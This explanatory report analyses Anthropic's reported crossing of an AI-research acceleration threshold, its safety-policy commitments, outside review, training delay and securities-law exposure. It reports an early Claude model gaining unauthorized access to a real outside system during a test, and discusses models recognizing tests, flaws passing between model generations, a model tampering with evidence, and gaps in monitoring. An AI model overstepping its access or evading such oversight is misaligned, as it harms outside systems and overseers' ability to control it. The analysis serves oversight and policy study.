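Kaplan wants laboratories to track several things together, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Measuring the speedup directly would help with the acceleration threshold, because Anthropic now has to infer most of it from finished models, which come late. If the pace rose from 15 AECI points a year to 29, the newest model two months later would be only about 2.3 points above the old trend, and one unusually specialized model can hide a change of that size. Model 2 was just 1.5 points above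 Mythos 5 on AECI despite a much better score on CoBench, and Mowshowitz suspected that its AECI score was too low because Anthropic had not given it a broad range of general skills.

Saturated tests make the delay worse, because a company that relies on them will conclude that it hasn't yet crossed the line, whether or not its research has sped up. In May, METR had asked for leading indicators, and the one it used to calculate 1.97 was in the private version of the August report.

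A doubling that began in the summer could therefore explain all of Anthropic's statements without any dishonesty. The company would have seen a figure just below two in August, become more confident as new models arrived in the autumn, and called the threshold imminent on 2 November and met on 10 November. METR, looking back with data up to October, would have found a July crossing plausible. The sequence would look the same if the pace had reached only 1.6 or 1.7 times the old one and Anthropic expected the next models to raise it further. Anthropic's redacted forecasts might show which happened. METR saw forecasts for a future model but could not publish them.

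## What must Anthropic do if the threshold is met, and could safeguards fall behind?

Meeting the acceleration threshold commits Anthropic mainly to reporting and outside review. It does not commit the company to slow down. The table lists the steps in version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy and how firm each one is.

| Step | Status | Condition or deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Discuss in a Risk Report whether it has crossed the threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough | Commitment | Next report due by mid-February 2027 |
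| Publish an analysis of an internal model with much greater risks than earlier ones | Commitment | Within 30 days of deciding that a model fits this description |
| Full external review of the Risk Report | Commitment | If the report covers a model over the threshold and has significant redactions |
| Security research, logging, alignment tests, attacks on its own safeguards | Company plan | Goals can change |
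| Security against leading states, and strong arguments that catastrophe is unlikely | Recommendation to the industry | None |
| Delay development | Depends on competitors | If Anthropic is clearly ahead, or if all its close competitors are demonstrably safe |

### Reports, reviewers and plans

Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The last one came out on 14 August, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for cybersecurity readers. In the next one, Anthropic must also explain whether the benefits of carrying on justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve the report and decide what the company does next. They then share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company.

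The board and the Trust must approve the report only if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers create much of the same risk anyway. Even then, the Trust may be a weak check. Mowshowitz concluded from the October S-1 that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that it looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

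The November determination was based on future models, so it may not have triggered the 30-day deadline, which applies to models already in use inside the company. If the 30 days did start on 10 November, the analysis is due on 10 December.

The rule on external review has a similar gap. It applies to a Risk Report that covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. Anthropic has declared the threshold met without naming a model that meets it, so it could arguably publish a heavily redacted report in February without having to get an external review. That would be hard to reconcile with the company's plan for this threshold, which includes external review and doesn't mention redactions. The Trust can also request an external review.

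When the rule applies, its terms are fairly strict. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the Trust must approve them. They receive a nearly complete report, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They must protect confidential information but can otherwise write what they like. METR had less freedom in October, when it reviewed the part of the August report about misalignment, meaning models that pursue the wrong goals. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though it redacted nothing. METR expects different terms in future.

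At this threshold, Anthropic plans to do more than its reporting duties require. It wants an "eyes on everything" system that logs all critical AI development and uses AI to search the logs for security threats, suspicious behavior by people or models, and training that departs from Claude's published constitution. It also plans "moonshot" research into security against the best-resourced attackers, and wants its internal testers to find more ways around its safeguards than the outsiders in its bug bounty program do. But Anthropic describes the items in its safety roadmap as public goals rather than "hard commitments". If it misses one, it has to discuss the failure in the next Risk Report.

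Anthropic's recommendations to the industry go further. A developer at this level should make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not steal or misuse its models to cause a catastrophe. This would probably take security around level 4 on the five-level scale of the research organization RAND. The developer should make the same argument about its insiders, including the chief executive, and about the models themselves. Anthropic adds that AI may by then be doing much of the research behind the risk assessment, so developers should consider whether a model has tampered with the evidence.

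### Does any of this require a pause?

No. Anthropic promises to delay development in only two situations, and neither seems to have applied in early December.

In the first case, Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It must then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. OpenAI's models are about as capable as Anthropic's, so Anthropic could hardly claim such a lead.

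In the second case, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor at this level can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic must then match their overall standard, and delay until it does. This commitment doesn't apply if even one competitor is careless, or is so secretive that Anthropic lacks the evidence.

Anthropic also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, which leaves the decision to its judgment. The earlier policy instead had what Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* called a binary trigger. Mowshowitz summed up version 3.0 as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". That summary understates a little how binding the reporting rules are, but it is about right for everything else.

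### How research could outrun the safeguards

Some safety work takes a fixed amount of time, however good the models are. Up to six months can pass between Risk Reports. At the recent pace of about 29 AECI points a year, Anthropic's models gain about 14.5 points in that time, a gain that used to take nearly a year. If the company keeps the same schedule, each report has to cover about twice as much progress as before, and an outside reviewer still gets 30 days to assess it.

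Anthropic has since added its own fixed wait of 14 days before it uses a new model to improve future ones, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026). This guarantees some testing time for each generation, however quickly new ones arrive. Automated tests can cover a lot in two weeks, but they will still miss problems that show up only after months of use.

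Human review is a bottleneck for a different reason. A rule from computing called Amdahl's law gives the overall speedup when only part of a job gets faster:

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

p is the share of the original time spent on the part that sped up, and s is how many times faster that part became. Suppose people used to spend 80% of a project writing code and running experiments, and 20% checking the results. If AI does the first part ten times as fast, the whole project goes about 3.6 times as fast, and checking now takes up 71% of the time. However fast AI makes the first part, the project can't go more than five times as fast unless people check faster or check less, so a manager in a hurry would look first at the time spent checking.

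Anthropic has already run into this. *When AI builds itself* reported that human code review had become a new bottleneck before output per engineer reached 45 times the 2024 average. If an engineer spent an hour a day reviewing a colleague's code in 2024, reviewing that colleague's output with the same care would now take 45 hours a day.

So Claude also reviews code, checking every proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it goes in. Anthropic looked back at past incidents on claude.ai and found that this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them. That is a real improvement, because those bugs had slipped past some of the best engineers in the field. But the review would have missed the other two thirds, and a subtle change in how a model trains is harder to recognize than a bug in a website. One employee said that on days when everything breaks, "I have no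 idea what I've been up to anymore."

Late warnings do more damage when research moves fast. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorized access to a real outside system during a cybersecurity test. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it online. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found out only in August. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a whole set, and staff noticed the gap while gathering material for METR. At double the old pace, a seven-month delay covers what used to be fourteen months of progress. The post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* mentions a longer lapse, an eleven-month gap in the automatic filters (classifiers) that are supposed to block help with chemical and biological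 weapons.

AI can also shorten such delays. After the January incident came to light, Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. A person working 2,000 hours a year would have needed about 77 years to read them at one minute each. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and nothing else as serious. Still, the earlier search that missed the January incident had also used AI agents, and the gap came to light only after a request from outside.

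Flaws that pass from one model to the next would be the hardest to observe. If Claude writes training tasks, grades answers and edits the training code for its successor, a flaw in Claude can affect all three. The successor may acquire the flaw and then help train the next model. Anthropic warned in June that misalignment that is rare today could become "more frequent but less understood" in this way, until people lose control.

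Whether a flaw grows or dies out depends on whether testing removes it faster than training passes it on. A flaw that becomes 50% more common with each generation of models is about eleven times as common after six generations, while one that becomes half as common each time falls to a sixty-fourth of its original level. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but faster research would get through the six generations sooner in either case.

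There is no public evidence that Anthropic's models have passed on a dangerous flaw like this. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model was very unlikely. But it had raised its rating of overall misalignment risk from very low to low, and it acknowledged that models might recognize tests more often than it believes. The report also includes a review of the risk assessment by Claude. This is harmless as an extra opinion, but relying on it would be a problem because a flawed model would be reviewing the argument that it has no flaws.

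### Can AI speed up safety work just as much?

If AI doubles the pace of everything, safety research may keep up. Anthropic's best evidence for this is an experiment from April on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. This matters because people will eventually have to supervise models more capable than they are. The researchers scored each method by how much of a gap it closed:

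share of the gap closed = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is how well the weak supervisor does alone, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the two in roughly a week. Claude agents, which proposed and ran their own experiments, closed 97%.

The agents worked for 800 hours in total, perhaps ten times as long as the two people, and used about $18,000 of computing power. The result is still impressive, because a company can buy more agent hours far more easily than it can hire alignment researchers. But the method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

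The scoring rules are the weak point of the comparison. Agents do best when they can try something, see a score and try again, and much capability research works like this. On one of Anthropic's standard tests, in which Claude tries to make the training code for a small model run faster, the speedup rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. Some safety research works like this too, but its most important question is whether a model has a dangerous flaw that the existing tests miss, and no score can reveal that. AI will probably speed up safety work a great deal and capability work somewhat more. Safeguards that depend on regulators, outside reviewers or new hardware may hardly speed up.

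### What would count as human oversight?

The two safeguards in the November amendment address these problems. One is a possible RSP rule requiring human review of certain research decisions. The other is Anthropic's statement that it has no plan to let Claude design frontier models without substantial human oversight and understanding.

Anthropic cannot breach the first of these until it adopts a rule, and how well the rule works will depend on which decisions it covers. Agents make thousands of small research choices a day, so requiring approval for all of them would either halt the research or lead reviewers to click "approve" without reading. A workable rule would cover only the few decisions that are hard to undo, such as starting a large training run, changing what a model learns from, or letting a new model work on its successors. A breach would then be easy to recognize, because a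 large training run, for example, would have started without anyone's approval.

The statement about designing frontier models is harder to apply. It would clearly be untrue if agents picked the data and methods for the next Claude, started the training run, and told the staff afterward. But if Claude writes a 200-page design and a researcher approves it after reading Claude's summary, a person has overseen the design, though it is debatable whether anyone has understood it.

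Nobody fully understands how even current models work internally, so "understanding" must mean something more modest, presumably knowing what is different about the new model and why. A company could test this by asking the people responsible to explain the main design choices without Claude's help, and to predict what would happen if they reversed one of them.

Anthropic's employees are the most likely to notice a breach. Under the RSP, at least 200 of them see the complete Risk Reports. Staff can report suspected violations anonymously, the company promises to protect them from retaliation, and the policy bars it from using non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. But this system covers only violations of the RSP, and the statement about designing frontier models is in the prospectus. Unless Anthropic also writes it into the policy, an employee who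 saw it broken might have nothing to report under the RSP. Reporting is also personally difficult, because the first person to notice that nobody understands a piece of work is usually the one who was supposed to understand it.

Outsiders have much less evidence. Anthropic commissions an outside compliance review about once a year, but it checks whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were good. METR had much more access, but had to leave most of its best evidence out of its report. If "eyes on everything" works, the logs would record which decisions a person had approved, but not whether the person had understood them.

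### The delays

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the alignment of its models and the security around their weights. He said that no specific incident was behind the decision and that the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). He also said that Anthropic might wait longer if its progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

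The dates are consistent. A run planned for 20 November and postponed by six weeks would start on 1 January, and an earlier planned date would make the delay longer. But the press accounts all rely on Amodei's essay, and outsiders cannot check when Anthropic had meant to start.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) notes that the delay applies to pretraining, not to all of the company's research. If all progress stopped for six weeks, Anthropic would lose a little over three AECI points, or nearly three months of progress at the old pace. The actual loss is smaller because researchers can keep improving existing models and looking for better methods, some of which may improve the January run.

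The change in staffing may matter more. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models) to work that includes alignment. This shifts people from teams that make the models more capable to teams that had been falling behind. It also suggests that Anthropic does not expect AI assistance alone to keep its safety work on pace.

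Postponing a training run slows research more than postponing a release does. When Anthropic withheld Model 2 from customers, for example, its own researchers could still use it to build the next model. A company that holds back its best model can therefore reduce the risk of public misuse without slowing its own research.

### Why Anthropic wants everyone to slow down together

Amodei wrote in the same essay that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build it first, the benefits are great, and he thinks safe AI is possible. If Anthropic ever came to think otherwise, he added, "we would stop". He does want the whole industry to go more slowly through the most dangerous period. He called for mandatory testing by governments or licensed outside organizations, and for rules that block the training or release of models above certain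 capability levels unless safety and security have improved to match.

That last proposal closely resembles the promise to pause that Anthropic dropped from the RSP in February. Anthropic's chief executive now wants the law to apply something like that promise, which bound only Anthropic, to all AI companies.

In their June essay, Favaro and Clark thought it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and expected that Anthropic would do so if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and could prove it. They argued that one laboratory could stop immediately, but this would mostly change who is in front. A meaningful pause would need several well-funded laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions and check on each other. Training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, and whoever cheats could take the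 lead. Arms control treaties have solved similar problems, but building the trust and the means of inspection took decades.

This is a good argument against a long pause by one company, but it is weaker against short pauses, since Anthropic has already postponed a training run on its own. The argument is also convenient for Anthropic, which told investors it would lose to its rivals if it failed to close the loop. Anthropic could do more alone than it has, such as lengthening the 14-day wait or committing to repeat the January delay before each new generation.

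Any shared agreement would also need a trigger that every party can verify, and Favaro and Clark add that someone would have to judge when it applies and when it ends. Anthropic's acceleration threshold would be a poor trigger. The company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and even METR, with confidential data, could give only a wide range for the speedup. A rival laboratory or a foreign government would have far less information.

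## Does the wording bind Anthropic, protect it or sell the company?

Anthropic can rewrite the RSP whenever it likes, but people who buy its shares can sue if its warning about the acceleration threshold was misleading. Going ahead with the research it warned them about would not by itself give them grounds to sue.

### What the SEC requires in a risk factor

Anthropic's list of risk factors runs to 93 pages. The SEC requires companies to discuss such risks under Item 105 of Regulation S-K, its rulebook for what they must disclose. The current text, reprinted by the National Law Review, calls for "the material factors" that make an investment speculative or risky. The SEC adopted that wording in 2020 in place of "the most significant factors", hoping companies would write about their own circumstances and drop generic risks, which might also shorten the lists.

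A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that the materiality of a possible future event depends on both its probability and its size. Buyers paid $81.34 billion for Anthropic's shares, so a 1% chance of losing everything is an expected loss of about $813 million. A danger can therefore belong in a prospectus even if the company thinks it very unlikely.

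The second half of the rule, as FindLaw gives it, requires a company to "concisely explain how each risk affects the registrant" (the company itself) or its shares. It doesn't require the company to explain how the risk affects anyone else, which is why human extinction appears in Anthropic's prospectus as a business risk. If the discussion of risks is longer than 15 pages, the company must add a summary of no more than two pages.

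### Who can sue, and over which version

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue if a registration statement contained an untrue statement of a material fact. They can also sue if it left out a material fact that the rules required or that was needed to keep its other statements from being misleading. The possible defendants include the company, its directors, everyone who signed the registration statement, and the underwriters (the banks that sold the shares).

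Directors and underwriters can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with reasonable care, but Anthropic can't. The Supreme Court has described an issuer's liability as "virtually absolute, even for innocent misstatements". Buyers don't have to prove that Anthropic meant to deceive them or, in most cases, that they read the passage.

Under a 1995 law, investors generally cannot win a private suit against an already public company over a forward-looking statement if the company labeled it as one and added meaningful cautions. Congress excluded initial public offerings from this safe harbor because buyers have no record of earlier public forecasts by which to judge the company. Anthropic's statements about its future models therefore did not have this protection. Under an older doctrine developed by judges, courts may still find that specific warnings alongside a forecast kept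 it from misleading anyone.

Section 11 applies to the registration statement as it stood "when such part became effective", which for Anthropic was 18 November. By then, the company had replaced "may imminently meet" with the statement that it had met the threshold. Nobody bought shares in the offering based on the 2 November wording, so that phrase is unlikely ever to be the basis of a section 11 claim. Any such claim would concern the 10 November wording, unless Anthropic revised the passage again in the final week.

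### Warnings about things that have already happened

A warning can be literally true and still mislead. If a company writes that hackers "could" steal its customers' data when they already have, readers will probably assume no theft has happened.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, applied this reasoning to Google's parent company in *In re Alphabet* (2021). In March 2018, Google had discovered that a bug in its social network, Google+, had exposed private data from up to 500,000 accounts over three years. An internal memo warned that disclosing the bug would attract regulators. Alphabet's risk factors described privacy failures as something that might occur, and the company then reported no material change to them in two quarterly reports. The court let the shareholders' claims over those reports go ahead, and Alphabet later settled for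 $350 million.

The same court went further in *In re Facebook* (2023). Facebook had warned that improper access to users' data could harm its business, although it knew the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had already obtained such data. Facebook argued that the warning was about harm to the business, which had not yet happened. Two of the three judges ruled the shareholders could sue, because the improper access had occurred and Facebook had presented it as hypothetical. The third judge thought this misread what Facebook had warned about.

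Facebook appealed to the Supreme Court, which heard the case in November 2024 and dismissed it sixteen days later without deciding it. That left in place the rule of the Ninth Circuit, which includes San Francisco, where Anthropic has its headquarters. Courts elsewhere have been more skeptical. In 2015 the Sixth Circuit reasoned that a risk factor is about the future, and that a reasonable investor would not infer much from it about the present.

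Both cases concerned companies that were already public, and the shareholders sued under the general antifraud rule, which requires them to prove intent or recklessness. The same reasoning applies to section 11 claims, which don't require that proof. For example, Facebook warned in its 2012 IPO prospectus that the shift to mobile phones might hurt revenue, but shareholders said it already had. A federal judge in New York let their section 11 claims proceed, and Facebook settled for $35 million.

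### What this means for the two sentences

No court has considered Anthropic's wording, and the SEC could not publish its letters to the company before 17 December. Until then, any legal explanation of the changes is inferred from case law.

Anthropic changed the sentence about noticing acceleration to describe a lapse that had happened rather than one that might, which looks like a standard response to *Alphabet*. Unless Anthropic made the discovery in the week between the filings, the October sentence described a past event as only a possibility. Anthropic corrected it in time for every buyer to see the change.

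The corrected sentence still gives no details of the missed acceleration. A buyer could argue that the details were material, and section 11 suits that argument because it covers some pure omissions. The main antifraud rule does not, as the Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab* in 2024. But the buyer would have to show that the details would have changed a reasonable investor's view of the company, and a reader who knows that Anthropic was late once has most of the warning already.

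"May imminently meet" is harder to judge, because under the RSP an expected doubling counts as well as an observed one. If, on 2 November, Anthropic already expected a doubling, "may" had the same defect as Facebook's "could". But there is some evidence that the company was undecided. Zinner reports, from METR's review of the August Risk Report, that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking that the July models had not crossed the threshold. If its own experts leaned that way, Anthropic could honestly say a few months later that a crossing was possible.

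The 10 November statement is a judgment about uncertain evidence, which courts treat as an opinion. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an opinion in a registration statement is not untrue just because it turns out to be wrong. The company is liable if it did not hold the opinion, if the opinion contains a false fact, or if the opinion is misleading because the company left out facts about its basis. Anthropic disclosed that its determination rested on a forecast and that it had not finished assessing the data, which meets much of the *Omnicare* test. To win a lawsuit, a buyer would probably need to find an internal forecast that contradicts the determination, and Anthropic has kept its forecasts confidential.

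METR published its estimate of a doubling five days before the second amendment. This gives Anthropic only limited help under section 11, which bars claims by buyers who *knew* of the untruth or omission, not by everyone who could have looked it up. But a widely reported fact is less likely to change a reasonable investor's picture of the company, so the report weakens any claim that Anthropic hid the acceleration.

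Even a buyer who proves all this has to have lost money. For someone who still holds the shares, the basic measure of damages is

damages per share = (price paid or $83, whichever is lower) − value when the suit begins

Someone who bought a share on the market for $100 and still holds it when it is worth $70 could recover at most $13. If all 980 million shares qualified, the total would be about $12.7 billion. Anthropic could reduce that amount by proving that something else caused the fall, such as a general drop in technology stocks. While the shares trade above $83, buyers who still hold them can recover nothing.

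This measure fits the subject badly. Suppose Anthropic understated how fast its research was going, and the truth came out a year later. If investors took the news as a sign that Anthropic was beating its rivals, the shares would rise and nobody could collect damages, however alarming the news was for everyone else. Section 11 would work better if Anthropic had exaggerated its acceleration and the shares fell when the promised models failed to appear.

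Buyers have one year to sue after they discover the problem, or reasonably should have, and at most three years from the offering. By November 2029, when the last possible claims expire, it should be much clearer whether the forecast behind the determination was right. Anthropic's later reports to shareholders will come under different rules, which let it, as a public company, claim the safe harbor for forecasts but not for statements about what has already happened.

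### What nobody can enforce through the prospectus

A risk factor is a disclosure, so a company meets its duty by describing the risk accurately. Neither Item 105 nor section 11 required Anthropic to slow its research after it told investors that safeguards might not keep up.

The prospectus does not turn the RSP into a contract either. In a passage of the November amendment translated by the Chinese technology site ITHome, Anthropic tells investors that the RSP sets out plans for monitoring and reducing risk as the company approaches recursive self-improvement. That statement would be false if Anthropic had no such plans, but changing them later would not make it false when it was made. Courts are also reluctant to read company policies as promises to investors. In 2017 the Ninth Circuit rejected a suit against Hewlett-Packard, whose chief executive had broken the company's ethics code,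 because the court considered such codes "inherently aspirational".

The table compares the rules that bear on Anthropic's conduct.

| Source | What Anthropic must do | Who can enforce it | Penalty or remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities Act, section 11 | Avoid material misstatements and omissions in the registration statement | Buyers of the registered shares | Damages, up to the offering price |
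| California's SB 53 | Follow the safety framework it publishes under the law, and not mislead people about catastrophic risk | The state's attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Delaware law on public benefit corporations | Balance profit, the people it affects and its stated purpose | Stockholders with large enough holdings | A court order |
| RSP | Publish Risk Reports and arrange reviews | Anthropic's own board, Trust and officers | None fixed in advance |

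In Delaware, stockholders of a listed public benefit corporation can sue over the balancing duty if together they own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At $83 a share, $2 million is about 24,100 shares, which many funds could afford. But the directors meet the duty if they were informed and disinterested and made a decision that some person of sound judgment might approve. A decision to keep up with OpenAI would almost certainly pass that test. The directors must also consider the interests of people affected by Anthropic's conduct, but those people cannot sue over the duty unless they buy shares.

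### How SB 53 differs

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, comes closer than securities law to regulating safety policies. Its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. The framework has to cover the thresholds a developer uses to identify dangerous capabilities and the risks from models it uses only internally, including the risk that those models get around human oversight.

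In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and described the RSP as its voluntary policy. The legal duty to comply therefore applies to the compliance framework, and breaking a promise that appears only in the RSP would not automatically break the law. Developers can also change their frameworks under SB 53, but they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days of a material change.

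SB 53's ban on misleading statements reaches further. It covers what a developer says anywhere about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, so it could apply to a prospectus. The attorney general could enforce it without finding a buyer who had lost money. But it excuses statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, a defense Anthropic doesn't have under section 11.

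SB 53 also probably does not cover a statement about the pace of research. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model escaping its developer's control, will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A doubling of AI progress may make such an incident more likely, but it is not itself an incident of that kind. If Anthropic had knowingly understated the pace of its research to the public, the attorney general would first have to persuade a court that the statement was about catastrophic risk.

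The fines are small for Anthropic, which at its third-quarter rate takes in $1 million of revenue about every eight minutes. SB 53's whistleblower protection may matter more. It covers staff who work on critical safety incidents if they tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger to the public, even if the danger doesn't involve a breach of the RSP. That includes some of what Anthropic's internal reporting system leaves out, though only for those employees.

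### Legal caution, sincere warning or promotion?

The law required Anthropic to disclose material risks, so its disclosure of this one is little evidence of its motives. A cynical company might have filed the same sentence as an honest one. The details of the wording and what Anthropic did without being legally required to are better evidence.

Legal caution explains the wording well, because a company that has warned its investors is harder to sue. Anthropic was worried enough about lawsuits to warn investors that its own public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". The difficulty of drafting such a warning was already obvious in September, well before the filing, when Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) called the end of civilization "a doozy of a risk factor" and included an attempt at drafting one.

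The timing fits too. Anthropic had to review METR's report for redactions before it was published on 5 November, so the company probably knew METR's main conclusion when it filed the amendment on 2 November. If Anthropic had kept the October wording, investors would have learned from an outside group three days later that the company's research had roughly doubled in speed, which any competent lawyer would have wanted to prevent.

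A cautious lawyer could have chosen the words "we have met this threshold", because a specific admission gives buyers less to complain about later. Vague wording got Alphabet and Facebook into trouble in the Ninth Circuit.

The main evidence that the warning is sincere is what Anthropic did outside the prospectus. In June, it wrote in *When AI builds itself* that recursive self-improvement "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". Anthropic published that essay, invited METR in and postponed its next training run voluntarily. The postponement is the strongest evidence because it puts the company at a disadvantage and came after the shares were sold, when a show of caution could no longer help the offering.

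Against this, Anthropic seems to have declared only in a securities filing that the threshold had been met, an unlikely choice for a company trying to alert the public. Mowshowitz also complained that the October S-1 played down how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety. If that is true, Anthropic's concern is more sincere than the prospectus suggests.

Skeptics suspect the warning is promotional, because a company that says its product may soon design its own successors is also telling buyers that the product is extraordinary. ITHome notes that skeptics can see an S-1 as a sales document as well as a disclosure, but thinks the warning deserves attention because Claude improved so much this year in programming, mathematics and cybersecurity. The Miami Herald had already raised a similar suspicion when Anthropic published its June essay, writing that "the safety message and the growth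 machine run on the same calendar".

The warning did not scare buyers away. Ingram (2026), in *Things to think about as Anthropic stock goes up and/or down*, points out that Anthropic priced its shares above the range it had proposed in the same filing where it stated that it had met the threshold. The final price was 6% above the top of the range, and with the extra shares the sale raised about a quarter more than the original plan would have at its highest price. But revenue was growing very fast, and nothing suggests that investors paid more because of a paragraph in the risk factors.

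The least convincing explanation of this passage is that Anthropic wrote it to promote the company, though that may explain other parts of the prospectus. Anthropic gave no figures for its future models, did not publicize the determination, and tied it to the possibility of losing control of its own research. Exaggerating would also have been legally risky. In 2024 the SEC fined two investment advisers a total of $400,000 for overstating their use of AI, and a company that invented a breakthrough to sell shares would face far larger legal claims.

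The most likely explanation combines the first two. People at Anthropic do seem to believe the danger is real, and the law gave their lawyers a reason to state that belief in specific terms in the prospectus. Other companies may copy the wording. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* treats the October S-1 as a model for later offerings. The closest comparison will be OpenAI, which had hired the law firms Cooley and Wachtell for its own listing by September. If OpenAI describes its research in similar terms, the wording will look more like an industry standard and less particular to Anthropic.

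### The public's risks, and the call for a subpoena

In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026), a dean at Tufts University's Fletcher School, criticizes the prospectus for considering harms such as job losses and rogue agents only as possible costs to the company. The prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of human skills. Chakravorti has compiled a register of 103 AI risks with the charity Oxfam, and wants Anthropic to file a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", about harms to everyone else.

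Some of his examples are a poor fit. A Dutch fraud algorithm, a Polish doctor whose skills faded and a Kenyan worker who labeled toxic text for OpenAI are real cases, but none involved Claude, and Anthropic can hardly report on other companies' harms. His main complaint is also with Item 105 rather than with Anthropic, which disclosed what the rule requires.

His proposal is more useful for AI research inside Anthropic. The statement would have to specify who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time, records and authority to overrule it. Anthropic's assurance that Claude will not design frontier models without substantial human oversight leaves out these details. Delaware law already requires public benefit corporations to report to stockholders at least every two years on how they have served the people they affect, so Anthropic could include the details in that report without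 any new law. According to Chakravorti, its disclosures so far describe effort rather than results.

The journalist Kelsey Piper wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic. Mowshowitz supports the idea and wants Congress to ask for METR's unredacted report and everything that Anthropic and Amodei "know and really think about this".

A lawsuit would be a slow way to get the same documents. Under the 1995 law that created the safe harbor, shareholders generally cannot demand a company's internal records until a judge rules that their complaint can proceed. They would have to explain why the determination was misleading before they could see the forecasts behind it. A congressional committee can demand documents to help it decide whether to write new legislation, without alleging that anyone broke the law, and trade secrecy is not normally a sufficient reason to refuse. The committee could read the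 forecasts in private, which would address Anthropic's concern that publishing them would help other AI developers.
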